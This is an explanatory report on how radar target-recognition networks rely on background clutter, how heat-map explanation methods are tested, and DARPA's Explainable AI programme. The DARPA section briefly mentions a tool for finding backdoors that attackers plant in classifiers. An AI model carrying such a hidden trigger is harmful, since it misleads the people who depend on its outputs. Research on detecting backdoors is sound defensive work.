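The MSTAR images in this test were 128 pixels across. The black square covered the central 96 pixels, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. At about 30 centimetres per pixel, the nearest visible ground was about 14 metres from the middle of the vehicle.

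That distance matters because some of the background in a radar image carries real information about the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues explain that pulses can bounce between the vehicle and the ground, leaving a signal in the background that depends on the vehicle's height. This might justify some use of the pixels right beside a tank, but probably not of grass 14 metres away. Shaya also tried a smaller black square, 64 pixels across, but accuracy rose only to 74.9%, so the nearer ground added very little.

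Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. It shows 40 models of civilian car, bus, truck and special-purpose vehicle, so it is evidence about the recognition method and not directly about tanks. A drone took radar images of the vehicles in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. Liu and colleagues criticise MSTAR for a "pseudo-correlation between target and background". A network that never saw the vehicles still scored 25 times better than guessing on ATRNet-STAR, so using five settings did not remove this correlation.

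Much of this is probably due to how the ordinary ATRNet-STAR test divides the images. It randomly assigns 70% to training and 30% to testing, and the collection includes each view in several polarisations (orientations of the radio waves). A test image can therefore show the same car on the same spot as a training image, and a network could identify the car by recognising the parking place. Shaya did not test this explanation, but did rule out another, that the vehicles' positions within the frame revealed what they were. A network that received only the position of the black square, with no radar image, scored 5.2%.

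A background-only score comes from a network trained only on the background, so it shows that the ground contains enough information to identify the vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information. To find out whether it does, Shaya used another ATRNet-STAR test, in which networks are trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil and then evaluated on scenes of the city, the factory and the woodland.

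| | New images, same scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes, the network did eight points better without the background, and the gain appeared in all three places. The whole-image network must therefore have been using the ground, which worsened its results in these scenes.

Still, 30.8% is a very poor score, and most of the fall from 94.7% has some other cause. Liu and colleagues describe one. Buildings and trees can change how the vehicle itself looks, by hiding it in their radar shadows or adding their echoes to its own. The eight points are also hard to interpret because the "vehicle only" square was 80 pixels across, while the box around a typical vehicle measured 45 by 45. About two-thirds of the square was still ground, so Shaya's figures don't measure how a network would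 do without it.

Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a large network that learns from a broad collection of data before engineers adapt it to particular tasks. SARATR-X had learned from about 180,000 radar images, which might have taught it to concentrate on vehicles. On whole MSTAR images, it and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1%. On background alone, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, compared with 73.3% and 63.3% for ConvNeXt. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does, and that the usual benchmark score does not show this.

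The first half of that conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, since these networks again had only background to learn from. In new scenes, removing the background improved SARATR-X by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt by 8, a small difference that is consistent with the first half. The second half is clearly right, because the two networks' MSTAR scores do not differ. Shaya's suggested reason, which nobody has tested, is that SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images, and most of a radar image is terrain.

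### Sharing out a score between regions

Another approach is to hide parts of the image from a single trained network. Belloni and colleagues tested a network that got 98% of the MSTAR test images right. Its accuracy fell to 27% when they blacked out the vehicles and to 33% when they blacked out the clutter instead. The results varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised the ZSU-234, an air-defence gun, 99% of the time from the vehicle alone. It recognised the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, 70% of the time from clutter alone, but only 5% of the time from the vehicle and its shadow.

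It is hard to say from such figures how much each region matters. Hiding either the vehicle or the clutter ruins the result, and the two losses add up to far more than 98 points, because the network uses the regions in combination. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way of dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Applied to an image, it treats the regions as players. It reveals them one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the network's score rises when each region appears. A region's Shapley value is its average rise over all the orders. As a formula:

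```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ]  ×  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

summed over every group S of regions that does not include i
```

N is the full set of regions, |N| is how many there are, and |S| is how many are in the group S. v(S) is the network's score for the correct label when only the regions in S are visible. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

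A radar image has three regions (vehicle, shadow and clutter), which gives eight possible groups. Suppose a network produces these scores, which are invented:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Vehicle | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter | 2 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 6 |
| Vehicle and clutter | 7 |
| Shadow and clutter | 4 |
| All three | 10 |

The vehicle, the shadow and the clutter can appear in six orders. In two of them the clutter comes first and raises the score by 2, from 0 to 2. In one it comes second, after the vehicle, and raises the score by 3, from 4 to 7. In another it comes second, after the shadow, and also raises the score by 3, from 1 to 4. In the remaining two it comes last and raises the score by 4, from 6 to 10. The average rise is (2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 6 = 3. The same procedure gives the vehicle 5 and the shadow 2. The three values add up to the full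 score of 10, so the clutter's share is 30%. Hiding only the clutter would have given 40%, and showing only the clutter would have given 20%.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated these shares for eight networks trained on MSTAR. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. Four of the eight are enough to show the pattern:

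| Network | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny was the most accurate of the eight networks and also relied most heavily on clutter. In half of the networks, clutter influenced the result more than the vehicle did. For some types of vehicle, A-ConvNet's score for the right answer even tended to rise when the vehicle was hidden.

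To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it. Engineers call this the signal-to-clutter ratio and express it in decibels. A vehicle four times as bright as the grass has a ratio of about 12 decibels. The ratio differed between vehicle types, and the differences were almost the same in the training and test images. A network could therefore use the brightness of the grass to lower its training loss, and doing so would also raise its test score.

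To check this, Li and colleagues brightened or darkened the clutter in each image so that the ratio took a random value between 11 and 14 decibels, whatever the vehicle. The clutter's share fell, which supports their explanation, but it stayed substantial in the networks with many parameters. They attribute the remainder to texture, the fine pattern of bright and dark points in the grass, which their adjustment left intact.

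The software that converts MSTAR's radar data into pictures complicates the brightness explanation. It stretches each picture to the same brightness range, so a vehicle with a very strong echo makes the grass around it look darker. Some of what the Shapley value assigns to clutter may therefore be indirect information about the vehicle. Shaya's background-only test avoids this problem because it sets the contrast from the visible pixels alone, and the network still scored 73.3%.

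The exact percentages also depend on what replaces a hidden region. Belloni and colleagues used black, which looks much like a shadow, so hiding the shadow changed the image very little. Li and colleagues used faint random noise. In both cases, the network has to score images unlike any it trained on, and theorems limit what attributions of this type can establish. The ranking of the networks is probably more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

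### What the researchers already had

Schumacher and colleagues found the background problem by ordinary testing in 2004, before the Shapley analysis. By 2018, as Shaya recounts, another group had trained a network on clutter alone and got more than 40% right. Li and colleagues knew which region to suspect and divided the images accordingly. Their Shapley analysis added a measure of the clutter's influence on each network, which let them change one property of the clutter and see whether that influence fell.

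They also needed an outline of the vehicle and its shadow in every image. The outlines came from a public collection whose makers had fitted three-dimensional computer models of the vehicles to the radar data. Fitting the right model requires already knowing which vehicle is in the image. An operator looking at a new image does not know this and needs the network to identify the vehicle.

A heat map that highlighted the ground would be harder for an operator to interpret than the one that highlighted snow in the husky experiment. A highlighted area beside a vehicle in a radar image might be background the network uses as a shortcut, the edge of a shadow that correctly indicates a tall turret, or an echo that bounced off the hull. The researchers could partly tell these apart because they had thousands of labelled images and time to run controls. Their finding was useful to people who could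 still change the training data or choose another network.

### Attempts to remove the background

The obvious remedy is to remove the background before training. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing tried this after saliency maps showed that a network relied on clutter for six of MSTAR's ten vehicles. The network trained on the vehicles alone reached 97.2% accuracy, against 97.6% for one trained on whole images. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they cropped MSTAR images more tightly, but they explain that cropping is difficult outside the laboratory. A fixed crop works on MSTAR because the vehicles are all of similar size, while software that traces each outline is complicated and may cut off parts of the vehicle.

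Geng and colleagues instead put different ground clutter behind the vehicles in MSTAR's test images, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, according to Shaya. They proposed doing the same to the training images, so that no type of vehicle always appears on the same ground. The reasoning is the same as in Dietterich's advice to photograph the insects in random order, but the change is made after the pictures have been taken.

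Dong and colleagues left the images unchanged and added a second network that learns to weaken background features. This raised the accuracy of VGG16, an older image network, from 92.8% to 98.6% on MSTAR. The result can't show that the method removes the influence of the background, as they present it, because the ground helps identify the vehicle in MSTAR's test images just as it does in the training images. A network that made better use of the ground would also score higher. Accuracy also improved in tests with a steeper viewing angle and with different versions of the same tank, but those images came from MSTAR too.

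Changing the scene is a better test, and Liu and colleagues tested ten networks this way. SARATR-X and ConvNeXt led on the ordinary ATRNet-STAR test, with 96.4% and 96.0%, but fell to 19.5% and 16.5% in new scenes. Shaya trained the same two networks differently and found them in the opposite order. HDANet, which also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings during training, did best in new scenes, but scored only 33.6%. In woodland it scored 27.6%, against ConvNeXt's 4.2%. On the ordinary test it scored only 89.1%, so a buyer relying on that score would have chosen another network.

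Shaya recommends that researchers publish background-only and vehicle-only scores beside every accuracy figure. This takes two extra training runs and no explanation tool, and buyers would at least know that a score of 99% may depend heavily on the ground around the vehicle.

### A change of angle

The angle at which a radar looks down can cause as much trouble as the ground around a vehicle. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some angles and tested them on images from others, keeping the number of training images fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45.

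Shaya also simulated a more realistic situation, in which a military's reference library covers all but a few vehicles at a given angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, the networks identified only 9% of the missing vehicles correctly, compared with 22% when they had seen no vehicles from that angle. They mislabelled nine in ten images of the missing vehicles as vehicles that the library did cover at that angle. They got 69% of the covered vehicles right, so they would have seemed fairly competent to a user. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but the published results only count labels and do not include the networks' confidence scores.

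An older US Air Force case does include a figure for confidence. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the Air Staff, described a recent trial of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) relayed them. The program first received data from a sensor looking at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from a different sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", and added, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

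Those are round figures a general gave in a talk, and Simpson's wording leaves open whether the program's average confidence was 90% or whether it was confident about nine answers in ten. The report doesn't identify the type of sensor. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, so this account doesn't show which change caused the failure, and there is no sign that the background did. Simpson attributed the failure to the wrong training data. The trial is five years old and is no guide to the accuracy of current Air Force software. It does show that a military program's confidence score can stay high under distribution shift while its accuracy falls sharply, which the testers discovered because they knew where the missiles were.

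An operator usually doesn't know that, but does know the angle of the radar. Shaya therefore proposes that systems in use compare the current angle with the nearest one in the library for each vehicle the software might name, and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. This rule needs no access to the inside of the network, but it would not catch a change in the ground, which has no single number to compare.

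## Testing whether heat maps describe the model

An operator who wants to know whether a network relied on the vehicle or on the ground around it usually has one image and no time for experiments. A saliency map, or heat map, is meant to show which parts of the image the network used, but it can look sensible without describing the network at all. Since 2018, researchers have tested the common types of map by randomizing networks' weights and by training networks to rely on known shortcuts, and others have proved limits on what some of these maps can show.

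### Three ways to draw a map

LIME and the Shapley analysis of radar images hide parts of a picture and record what happens to the score. Many other maps come from calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described the simplest kind. In training, software works out how fast the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. To draw a gradient map, it leaves the weights alone and works out how fast the score for one label would change if each pixel grew slightly brighter:

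```
M(i) = | ∂S / ∂x(i) |
```

S is the score for the label, x(i) is the brightness of pixel i, and M(i) is the heat at that pixel. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. The map shows only which pixels would move the score most if they changed very slightly.

The gradient can be zero for an input that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

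Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, which for photographs is often an all-black image. The software moves from the baseline to the real image in small steps and computes the gradient at each one:

```
IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × average of ∂S/∂x(i) on the straight line from b to x
```

Here b is the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so x gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. The method therefore serves a different purpose, which is to divide that difference among the pixels.

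The answer depends heavily on the baseline. The eight-number radar network from the beginning gave an output of 1, or "missile", for a track at 300 metres per second and 1 kilometre. These are its attributions:

| Method | Speed | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline a stationary object on the ground | 4.2 | −5.2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline an aircraft at 200 m/s and 3 km | −0.2 | 7.2 |

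The network's output is 2 for the object on the ground and −6 for the aircraft, so the two pairs of attributions correctly add up to −1 and 7. Altitude counts against "missile" when the track is compared with the object on the ground, because the track is higher, and strongly for it when the track is compared with the aircraft, because the track is lower. Both rows are correct, but an operator who saw only one could easily misread it.

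Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works on a late stage of the network instead of on the pixels. Most image networks of that period had convolutional layers, in which units look for the same pattern at every position in the image. The responses to one pattern form a grid, called a feature map. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last such layer and weights each by how much it raises the label's score:

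```
α(k) = average over the grid of ∂S / ∂A(k)
map  = ReLU( Σ α(k) × A(k) )
```

A(k) is the feature map for pattern k. Suppose that in one cell of the grid a wheel pattern has a response of 3 and a weight of 0.5, while a foliage pattern has a response of 4 and a weight of −0.25. The heat there is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The map shows where the image contains patterns that raise the score for the label. It is coarse, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. If that grid were stretched over an MSTAR image 128 pixels across, each cell would be about nine pixels wide, enough to blur the line between a hull and the grass beside it.

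### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a heat map that describes what it has learned should change when random numbers replace those weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on a trained Inception network. They randomised its layers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and drew new maps at each stage. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

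| Method | What happened to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object remained, signs changed | Mixed |
| Gradient × input | Outline of the object remained, signs changed | Mixed |
| Guided Backprop | Hardly changed | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed | Fail |

Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient map that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which makes the map sharper. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by a Grad-CAM map.

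In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these meaningless labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer.

The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network. Integrated gradients had a different problem because it multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero whatever the weights are, so the object's shape shows through. On a radar image, this would tend to highlight the vehicle's bright metal corners even if the network relied on the grass, and an analyst would probably find such a map reassuring.

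### What a pass is worth

Before the final paper appeared, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) criticised an earlier version in *A Note about*. That version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), was also by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. Sundararajan and Taly objected that it ignored whether attributions were positive or negative and counted pixels that the baseline had forced to zero. With both corrected, integrated gradients for the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. The corrections resolve the numerical problem, though Sundararajan and Taly accept that more work is needed on how viewers interpret the difference. The final paper therefore reports results with and without signs.

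Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures had distorted the results. If a photograph contains one centred object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so similar maps from trained and untrained networks may both be right. They put two objects in each picture, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the espresso. Guided Backprop passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones.

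Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of random noise scores very well on the randomisation test, because it never resembles the map before it. They also pointed out that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers do not respond to a stretch of calm water, the later layers cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map should leave the water dark both before and after randomisation. When they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, Guided Backprop predicted the fall in the model's score better than the gradient or integrated gradients did.

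These critics agree that a map should depend on the network, but they dispute that the test can rank methods, and they seem to be right. The test works better for rejecting a tool for a particular job. If a navy's software draws the same map of a ship for the trained network and a scrambled one, that map is no help in checking the trained network. Passing the test means much less than failing it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) got gradient × input to pass with a small modification that brings in the scores for the other labels.

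The main alternative test is to hide the highlighted regions, as Binder and colleagues did, but there is no agreed way to do it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces the hidden pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, finds that results also depend on the size of the patches and on whether the tester tracks the score for the predicted label or the correct one. When a score falls after pixels are hidden, the map may be good, or the network may just be reacting to a picture unlike any it has seen. Sundararajan and colleagues had designed their method from mathematical principles because of this ambiguity.

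### Planted shortcuts

Planting a known fault in a network avoids part of this problem, because researchers then know what a good map should show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background.

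To test whether a network had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then compared three kinds of tool. Four of the tools drew heat maps: the gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop, and SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how much a score depends on a concept, but the user must name the concept and supply examples of it. The last tool listed the training images that most influenced an output.

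When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the heat maps highlighted it. But the maps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not rely on it. The figures below compare each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and anything above 0.75 counts as highly similar.

| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
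|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog images, the heat maps barely distinguished a network that depends on the tag from one that ignores it, and the gradient maps even matched the tag better for the network that ignores it. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blurred background, even to researchers who knew it was there, and TCAV also had difficulty detecting it.

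Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. The researchers simulated this by comparing maps from faulty and sound networks on images without the tag. For the hand images, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the four methods, and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. The three low figures count as weak similarity on the paper's scale, so those maps did differ. But an engineer with only one network has no sound version to compare it with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

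Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, the median rating for a faulty network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of the tools tested, so the explanations lowered confidence somewhat but didn't lead people to reject the network. With the warning, only the TCAV group's median fell to 2, while the median for people who saw SmoothGrad maps stayed at 3.

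Heat maps can sometimes reveal unknown faults, as Dietterich's insect photographs showed. But the bubbles had a visible shape, while the brightness and texture of radar clutter are closer to the blur than to the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defends some explanation tools against the paper's conclusion and proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of tool detect unknown shortcuts.

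### An impossibility theorem

Better maps of the same type would not solve the whole problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular tool based on the Shapley value. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the score for the input minus the score (or average score) for the baseline.
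- **Linearity.** If the model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- **A rich enough class of models.** The model could combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can.

The baseline must also include cases outside the small range of changes the user is asking about, and a black image nearly always meets this requirement.

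Suppose the user wants to decide between two possibilities, for example that making a patch brighter raises the score or lowers it. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first possibility when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly accepting the second, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that a user who relies only on the attribution cannot get past

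```
specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1
```

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin.

An example with one input shows why. Two networks score an object as a missile from its speed alone, with a stationary object as the baseline. In network P, the score rises steadily from 0 to 4 at 300 metres per second and keeps rising. In network Q, it rises from 0 to 5 at 200, drops back to 4 at 300 and keeps falling. For an object moving at 300 metres per second, completeness gives speed an attribution of 4 in both networks, because speed must account for the whole difference from the baseline score. But if the object went a little faster, P's score would rise while Q's would fall. The proof extends this idea. Changing a network's scores somewhere between the baseline and the input can produce any attribution without changing the network's behaviour near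 the input.

The same thing happens in the eight-number radar network without any special construction. Compared with the aircraft, altitude got +7.2 and speed got −0.2, yet climbing would lower the missile score and flying faster would raise it.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether these methods also fail on the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests covered only single pixels, which is harsher than ordinary use because people don't usually read a heat map to learn about one pixel. However, the theorem also extends to groups of pixels.

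The theorem still allows all common methods to describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient to describe the effect of sufficiently small changes. A user can also test one specific question directly by changing the input and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. If a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, five random tries detect this at least 92% of the time by their formula. For ten pixels changing together, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 tries, and the number grows exponentially as more pixels are added.

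In practice, this takes much less work when researchers already have a good guess about what the model relies on. Before drawing any heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues identified their faulty networks by pasting in the tag and counting how many labels changed. Li and colleagues tested their idea about radar clutter by changing the clutter's brightness.

Other results concern features that occur together, such as low altitude and high speed in the missile tracks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. The speed-only and altitude-only missile networks from earlier fit the same tracks equally well, but a ranking faithful to one is wrong for the other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found that ordinary attributions fail on correlated features even for very simple functions, but that attributions to whole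 groups of features can work. This gives some support for dividing a radar image into vehicle, shadow and clutter instead of scoring each pixel.

### When the tools disagree

Engineers who run several explanation tools to avoid relying on any one will often find that the tools disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 routinely ran more than one tool, and 21 had often seen tools disagree about the same output. They counted it as disagreement when the tools picked out different features, put them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the label. They did not count differences in the numbers alone, since the tools use different scales.

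The researchers then compared six methods. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the most important words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both score patches, agreed most closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels, agreed least, with a correlation of 0.001.

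Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods answer different questions. The three rows of attributions for the radar track also disagree, and all three are correct. But users often have no way to choose between methods. In a separate survey, 86% of responses about resolving disagreements were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) found that even a single method can produce a different explanation when only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, is changed. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes in its review of the field.

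### The case for attributions

Defenders of heat maps can fairly reply that much of the criticism is about using the maps to answer questions they weren't built for. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) acknowledge that earlier claims about the uniqueness of integrated gradients had counterexamples, but they give four sets of principles that each single out the method among a class of methods. Someone who wants to divide a score among the inputs, relative to a known baseline, therefore has good reason to use it. The method doesn't help an operator who wants to know what would happen if the tank stood on sand.

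Selvaraju and colleagues also report that their maps had practical value, helping untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both gave the same predictions and helping researchers identify bias in a dataset. As with the newsgroup classifiers, the untrained people were choosing between networks, not judging a single output.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features in language models with what happened when the researchers altered those features directly. SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of each feature's effect, which is modest but better than chance, and a correlation close to zero with its direction. Such attributions may therefore help researchers choose which features to test first, but direct tests are still needed to establish what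 those features do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, and offers a checklist for reporting how an attribution was made.

### One image on the operator's screen

If the software uses a method that has passed a randomisation test on similar images, a map of one image can tell an operator:

- which small changes in brightness would move the score most, if it is a gradient map;
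- roughly where the patterns that raised the score are, if it is a Grad-CAM map;
- that a visible cue the operator already suspects, such as a marker beside the vehicle, deserves a direct test;
- that the image needs a second look, if most of the heat is far from the vehicle.

The map cannot tell the operator:

- whether the label is right, since a network can use the correct part of a vehicle and still name the wrong one;
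- why an area is highlighted, for example whether the network used a turret's shadow or the grass under it;
- that the network ignored the areas without heat;
- what the label would be if the same vehicle stood on different ground;
- whether the network relies on a shortcut that is missing from this image, or on one with no visible shape, such as blur.

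## DARPA's programme and experiments on people given explanations

A heat map can describe a network correctly without helping people decide when to believe the network, so finding out whether an explanation helps requires testing it on people. From 2017 to 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA paid for many such tests in a programme called Explainable AI. Other researchers have run experiments on online volunteers and army cadets.

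### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted explanations for the people who use AI systems rather than the engineers who build them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's recommendations or actions and so needs to understand the reasons for them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists what such a person would want to know: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. A heat map might help with the first question and perhaps the second. The next three concern the system's behaviour across many situations, so an explanation of one output can't answer them.

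The programme had two problem areas. In data analytics, software searches huge collections of images and video and suggests items to an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which to report and which to pursue. The suggestions often include false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends drones or other autonomous systems on a series of missions, reviews afterwards what they did and why, and decides which tasks to give them in future.

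Eleven teams built explanation systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified networks to learn features people could name. Others used more readable kinds of model, or treated a trained network as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour, as LIME does.

The research teams built very different tools, and Turek gives several examples in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from the programme's last year. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a classifier's reading of a chest scan by showing radiologists similar cases. Carnegie Mellon made a tool that helps people find backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a classifier. A team at Berkeley developed a technique that needs no user. It compares the evidence a classifier uses for an image with the evidence the classifier used in training. This comparison raised accuracy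 on pictures of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%.

The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions: a system with explanations, the same system without them, the same system with only partial explanations, and a standard system with none. The teams were to measure whether users found the explanations clear and useful, understood correctly how the system worked, did the task better, and trusted the system when they should. DARPA had planned to move all the teams on to common problems, but it decided that a variety of tasks would be more useful. The programme therefore produced many separate experiments and no direct comparison of the eleven approaches.

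About 12,700 people took part. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked through it alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek lists the main lessons:

- Users prefer a system that gives explanations with its decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for them to help.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and particularly in unusual cases.
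- The effort of interpreting them can make users do worse.

The slides give no figures for any of these. The first lesson is little evidence for the others, since people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. Even a good understanding of the system may not be enough to improve them. In the Rutgers test, radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition.

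### The tank game with no clear winner

Oregon State University's team compared kinds of explanation directly. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a simple computer game in which an AI controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must choose which to attack. The 124 participants had no training in AI. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps of the game, one saw bars showing how many points of each type the AI expected from its choices, and one saw both the maps and the bars.

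Each participant predicted 14 of the AI's decisions, one at a time, and saw the actual decision and any explanation after each prediction. At the end of the two-hour session, participants wrote down how they thought the AI worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with none. For predictions, the bars helped more than the maps, but in every group the success rate varied greatly from one decision to the next. No group showed any sign of improving over the session. This is probably the most discouraging result, because an operator who has studied a dozen explained decisions ought to be better at anticipating the next one.

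The researchers wondered whether people were struggling to form a coherent picture of the AI because the AI had no coherent model of the game. They built a second AI, for a version of the strategy game StarCraft II, that predicts the consequences of possible moves and searches through them before choosing. Its explanation showed part of that search. In a small study, 11 students who saw this explanation made 48 comments that used it to discuss the AI's reasoning, while 11 students whose explanation had no look-ahead made 20 such comments. The researchers found this encouraging, but noticed that participants were using up their energy working out how to investigate the AI.

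### After-action review

The US Army has used after-action reviews to investigate decisions since the 1970s. After an exercise, the unit goes over what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. The Oregon State team adapted this into After-Action Review for AI. A facilitator explains the setting and the AI's objective. The user then asks the same questions about one decision after another and finally draws general lessons.

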